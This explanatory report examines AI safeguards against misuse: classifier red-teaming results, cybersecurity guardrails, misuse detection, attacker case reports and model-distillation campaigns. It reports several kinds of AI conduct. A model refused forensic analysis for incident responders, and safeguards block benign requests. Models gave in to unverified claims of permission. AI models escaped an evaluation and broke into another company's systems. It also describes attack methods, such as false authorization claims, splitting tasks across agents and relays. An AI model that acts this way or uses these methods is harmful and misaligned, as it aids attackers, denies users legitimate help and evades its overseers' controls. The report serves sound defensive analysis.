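Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", 87% below the 2025 system's 0.38%. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which is the safer reading because nobody sorted the traffic into harmful and harmless. The paper also reports a refusal rate of 0.073% for the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design, and the final system's rate is only about a third lower than that. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused a smaller share of queries than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The systems protected different models, so small differences between these rates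 may come from the traffic.

### What red-teamers had to achieve

To test whether expert red-teamers could get past its guardrails, Anthropic gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a method of getting them answered. A language model graded each response against a list of key points, which it had drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. A response counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

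| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

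Anthropic describes this as the strongest result of the four, but the numbers are too small to rank them. If the final system were as weak as the older design, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The evidence that the final system needs far less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

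The rate of 0.5 per 100,000 isn't a miss rate, either, because most red-teaming queries are failed attempts, and a method that works once may keep working. The definition of success also leaves out attacks that matter. A method that gets full answers to five questions doesn't count as high-risk, although a real attacker might need only one answer.

Contest participants can also miss a weakness. None found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

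### The same design for cybersecurity

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it considered too capable at hacking to offer to the public without further safeguards. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design, with a probe and classifier for cybersecurity. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of being refused.

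Anthropic and outside testers examined these safeguards in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark of openly offensive hacking tasks | The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions |
| Harmful single requests, with and without 30 published jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Automated attacker that could retry and split tasks up | It completed 5% of tasks |
| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts | Two methods each worked on one task, none was universal |
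| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Testers got answers to single questions within hours |

The first result, a 99.3% detection rate, applies only to sessions in which nothing disguised the purpose. The 410 sessions also cover only 41 software flaws, so they aren't 410 independent cases. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag a session, which is acceptable only if the model hasn't produced anything dangerous by then.

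The second and last results show that how well the guardrails hold depends heavily on the attacker. Published jailbreaks failed completely on single requests, but AISI's experts developed a new jailbreak in a few hours. With about two more days, they sometimes got through several steps of a longer attack, though they couldn't reliably complete one. AISI called these findings interim and warned against using the experts' times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

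The contest result looks much stronger, but Anthropic lists reasons for caution. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point after a block, and they attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A separate private contest on Fable 5 produced no successes, but it received only 2,000 submissions. The automated attacker, which could go back after a block, completed 57% of tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, so the fall to 5% is good evidence of improvement against this attacker.

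The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware from the guarded model and failed. It reported that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of the work, once enough pieces had appeared together. A guardrail that reads a whole conversation can therefore catch some tasks whose individual steps look ordinary. The test does not show whether it could do so when the steps come from separate accounts.

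### Blocking benign requests on purpose

Fable 5's false-alarm rate looks very different from the earlier system's 0.05%. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Part of the gap comes from counting sessions instead of queries, since a rate of 0.05% per query is about 1% per session of 20 independent queries. The rest probably reflects the wider range of topics and a deliberate choice of threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

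Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and after the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone from June 12 until July 1. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding, but Anthropic did not publish how many more.

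Anthropic began cautiously in biology, blocking almost every query. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and trained the classifier on new examples.

Such a drop can occur because the classifier better separates harmless from harmful questions, because it lets more of both through, or through a mixture of the two. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Without detection rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how many more attacks get through, if any.

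For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable. Its safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

Sending blocked requests to another model makes false alarms less disruptive for users but harder to count. The Fable 5 system card reports that the model refused 0.01% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects when developers used it without extra instructions. If a classifier diverts a harmless question to a weaker model that answers it, the user gets a worse answer, but this presumably doesn't count as a refusal.

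### Looking for what the guardrail missed

An operator can use a second, better detector to search past traffic for misuse that the first one missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

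That discovery is direct evidence that a production system can have serious blind spots. The 78% is harder to interpret because it is measured against another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both methods miss. Suppose the stronger classifier finds only half of all harmful conversations and makes no false alarms. Self-assessment would then catch between 39% of the total, if it finds none of the conversations the classifier missed, and 89%, if it finds all of them.

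The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had mistakenly turned off both blocking and logging for these chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

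This is weak evidence about the public, because contractors do assigned work and the check could also have missed things. But 62 suspicious transcripts in 133 million chats is about one in two million. If serious attempts were anywhere near that rare in ordinary traffic, almost all of the 500 flags per million exchanges in the shadow deployment would have been false alarms or minor cases. The episode also supports a warning in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that errors in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier.

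Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, so it can't search their past traffic to connect suspicious requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company began a public test of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

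### Why the figures don't carry over to other topics

Developers can also measure detection on test prompts whose labels they know, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Anthropic reports a detection rate of 94.8% and no false alarms for a nuclear weapons classifier that it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested on a few hundred artificial prompts. If 100 of those prompts were benign, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is 60 times the flag rate of the production system. These detection rates do not measure the share of real attacks that a guardrail stops, because real attackers choose their own wording.

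Guardrails tend to be strongest on the topics where companies have worked hardest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Protection elsewhere is much weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found almost no relationship between a model's capability, as measured by benchmark scores, and its resistance to jailbreaks. The institute, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, says the differences usually reflect how much effort a company has put into its defenses.

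Some attacks fall outside these guardrails. Anthropic lists web scraping and fraud without malware among the activities that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover. It also says it doesn't try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, which it publishes. A company that builds a clinic's chatbot on such a model gets strong protection against questions about weapons, but not against membership inference, which involves no forbidden topic.

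## Case reports: what real attackers typed and how they were found

Few attackers in published case reports worked as hard as the red-teamers who tested Anthropic's classifiers, though most asked about less heavily guarded topics. Many just told the model they had permission. Others sent requests that were each ordinary on their own.

### Chat logs that attackers left exposed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files from people who used AI for hacking and fraud. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save these files on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

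Talos found that users usually claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it, and the model complied without requiring proof. Some users described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Others split the work over several sessions or described it in neutral terms. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks, and concluded that guardrails gave little protection on any of the platforms.

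In one log, a bulk emailer wanted to send messages about an "account update" to millions of people. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The emailer then said that the addresses belonged to former users of the site. The model couldn't check this claim, but it accepted it, reversed its answer, and even explained away file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

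Models sometimes refused or objected, with mixed results. One would not test a company's systems without written authorization. Another supplied a working version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and only then repeatedly objected to helping the person building it. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to an unrestricted model, which did the work.

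These logs are good evidence that such failures happen, but they can't show how often. Talos studied a convenience sample, the logs it happened to find, and doesn't report how many it collected or what share of requests the models refused. In two of its cases, the recovered files include no conversation in which a model helped with the attack itself. Cisco also sells security products, and a Talos researcher told Axios that companies shouldn't trust model guardrails and should build their own protections.

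Talos also uses "guardrails" to mean any protection, including the model's own training. Most of the resistance it quotes is objections the model wrote. If a separate filter had flagged an account for later review without blocking anything, the user's log would not show it. The logs are therefore better evidence about models' refusals than about filters.

### Requests with nothing to flag

Some attackers didn't need to make a false claim, because no single request revealed what they were doing. Talos describes Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles. No agent was given the full objective, so no single task looked like a complete attack. The operators broke into several organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

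Anthropic had already encountered automated attacks of this kind. In November 2025 it described an espionage campaign, probably state-backed, that it had reconstructed from activity across sessions. According to its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, now works in a similar way.

Fraud can be just as hard to recognize from the text. A company in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked with the personas in two weeks. Anthropic says the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

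Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a malware program that prompts Google's Gemini model to write code, then uses that code to download and run more malware. Google's researchers say the prompt "is not malicious in its own right" and that people would be unlikely to consider it malicious without the context, which the researchers had because they were examining the malware itself. In a May update, the group adds that attackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

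In two biology cases, researchers in state-supported programs were redesigning toxins, mostly with therapeutic aims, but the same work could have led to toxic agents. Anthropic says its biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because the classifier targets known weapons and can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for getting around its regional restrictions, a violation it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

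### How providers recognized distillation campaigns

The largest publicly reported campaigns built from ordinary-looking requests are attempts to copy a rival's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account over the whole period.

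One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many genuine customers might write something similar. Anthropic says the purpose became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The wording and volume of the prompts suggested extraction, but they didn't reveal who was responsible. For that, Anthropic used other evidence:

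- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.
- Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees.
- The timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Unlike the attackers in Khilar's simulations, these companies left enough traces for Anthropic to link their accounts. The report doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of evidence, so it's unclear whether Anthropic would have found the campaigns from the queries alone.

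Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The example prompt it gives contains an unusual instruction about which language Gemini should think in. The case suggests that campaigns with a recognizable instruction can be caught while they are running, but it is little evidence about campaigns without one.

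### A shared prompt and a relay

Two campaigns in Anthropic's September report differ greatly in how much they resemble natural traffic. The first, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and Anthropic calls it the largest distillation attack it has measured. In the second, Moonshot ran a relay that secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

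The table also includes a campaign by Xiaomi, which sent conversations between its own model and users to Claude. The last column follows from the reported figures:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
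| Moonshot's relay, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over the three months. The figure of 3,500 accounts applies only to the peak, and one group alone contained nearly 5,000 accounts. If 5,000 accounts had been active every day, each would have averaged about 330 exchanges a day. Few people have that many, although a company's software easily could.

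Alibaba's requests also shared a fixed prompt, added by its software, that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Once a provider recognizes such a prompt in one account, it can search for the same text in all the others, even if the accounts don't share a payment method or an address.

The relay left much less for a monitor to detect. Six requests a day is about 40 a week, close to the 33 from a typical account in Khilar's data. Real people wrote the requests for their own purposes and had no reason to share a template or keep to a narrow topic. The relay was extraction because Moonshot saved at least some of the answers to train its models, and it did this outside Anthropic's service.

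This is why Khilar considers relays the hardest case for a monitor that uses only queries, but real relays may not match natural traffic exactly. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, which ran a similar relay, forwarded requests only from selected users of certain coding tools. Such traffic would contain an unusual amount of programming, although it might still look normal for a service with many software developers. Moonshot also tried to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from the saved exchanges, which required further requests that no ordinary customer would send.

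The accounts may also have sent more than six requests a day, because that rate counts only the requests Moonshot relayed, and several organizations can share a network of fraudulent accounts. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

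For accounts like these, Anthropic looks for irregular activity and for details that connect them to a known proxy network, a service that resells access through accounts it controls. It then tries to identify the organization behind them instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity. Monitors that link accounts depend on this kind of evidence, and it may be the only kind available for a well-matched relay.

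Account evidence can also mislead. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. The hacker's requests blended into the traffic of the keys' owners, so a monitor that judged each account's history would have judged the attacker's requests together with an innocent customer's.

### Attackers who adapt after a block

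Detecting a campaign doesn't necessarily end it. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Another company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful methods in a larger attack. The detection rate on the test requests would have looked high but been a poor guide to the larger attack.

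Strong guardrails can also send attackers to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they considered less well protected. The safeguards protected Fable, but they didn't stop Zhipu from collecting the data it wanted.

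### The US government's advice

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that accuses Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on a large scale. It names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to the agencies, these companies spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point, and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

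The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. These signals are suited to detecting a campaign with hundreds of exchanges per account per day, but an account that relays six requests a day would probably pass both checks. The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they observe, which could help detect a campaign too small to notice on any one service.

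A more controversial recommendation is to subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the answers are less useful for training. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a large business customer or a benchmarking project can look much like a distillation campaign. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing. The provider would also have a harder time counting false alarms, since customers can't complain about a restriction they don't know about.

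The accusations are disputed. The Next Web reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed them as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't inspect its account records. The advisory gives the accusations official support, but it isn't fully independent evidence because, according to SecureWorld, it also refers to disclosures by the AI industry.

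### Defenders who can't get help

Guardrails can also fail by blocking people who are defending against an attack. In July 2026, AI models escaped from an OpenAI security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cisco Talos notes that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The defenders at Hugging Face could not relax the safeguards on the main cloud-based model they were using. A later Talos newsletter reports that this model refused to analyze forensic data from the break-in, which delayed the response.

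The mistake is understandable because evidence from a break-in includes the attacker's commands and code, so a request to explain it can resemble a request for help with an attack. The newsletter doesn't specify how long the delay lasted or whether the model or a separate filter refused the request. It is also a second-hand account from a company that advises customers on choosing AI systems for security work. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often models refuse their legitimate requests and have another model ready. Published rates would be much more informative than one incident.

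The chat logs contain legitimate work too. One person gave a model detailed rules for a bug bounty, including which systems it could test and what each type of flaw was worth. The model helped document more than 40 findings. Talos considers this person a genuine researcher. But an attacker could write similar rules, and a filter that reads only the conversation can't check whether the company agreed to them.

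Analysts can be unsure of a user's intent even when they have much more evidence than a filter does. Talos examined 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking security tester in Brazil. Some of the material pointed to ordinary consulting, including test spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company. But the tester also tried passwords on shared servers after acknowledging that the servers didn't belong to the target. Talos didn't determine whether the work was legitimate. If analysts can't label a user after reading 64 sessions, a benchmark that labels single prompts from such users as benign or malicious will contain errors.

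Asking users for proof of permission works better if someone can verify it. A link to a bug bounty program shows that the program exists and which systems it covers, but doesn't prove that the user will report flaws instead of exploiting them. For advanced biology, Anthropic concludes that the only safe approach is to offer the most capable help through programs for users it has already vetted.

### Which campaigns appear in reports

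All of these cases became public because a provider caught the attackers or the attackers made a mistake. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it took broader action against several hacking groups based on their "operational security failures". Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found. Neither collection is a random sample of attacks, and both exclude campaigns that nobody noticed.

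This selection can badly distort the apparent mix of attacks. Suppose 50 campaigns are crude and 50 closely imitate natural traffic. If providers catch 80% of the crude campaigns and 4% of the careful ones, their reports will describe 40 crude campaigns and two careful ones. A reader would conclude that about 95% of campaigns are crude, when the true share is half.

Exposed logs have different biases. People who leave their files open to the internet may also take less care over their prompts, which would help explain why Talos found so few sophisticated methods. Attackers whom a guardrail stopped at once would leave little behind, so the logs may also make guardrails look weaker than they are. Providers' reports may make guardrails look stronger than they are, because they cover only attacks that the providers detected.

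Combining the two kinds of evidence could let a provider estimate its detection rate, which neither kind allows alone. Attackers who expose their logs do so whether or not the provider has noticed them, so the provider could check how many of them it had already flagged. If it had flagged 20 of 50, its detection rate for that group would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The estimate would apply only to careless attackers, and the rate for careful ones would probably be lower. Talos hasn't published such a comparison, and neither have Anthropic or Google in these reports.
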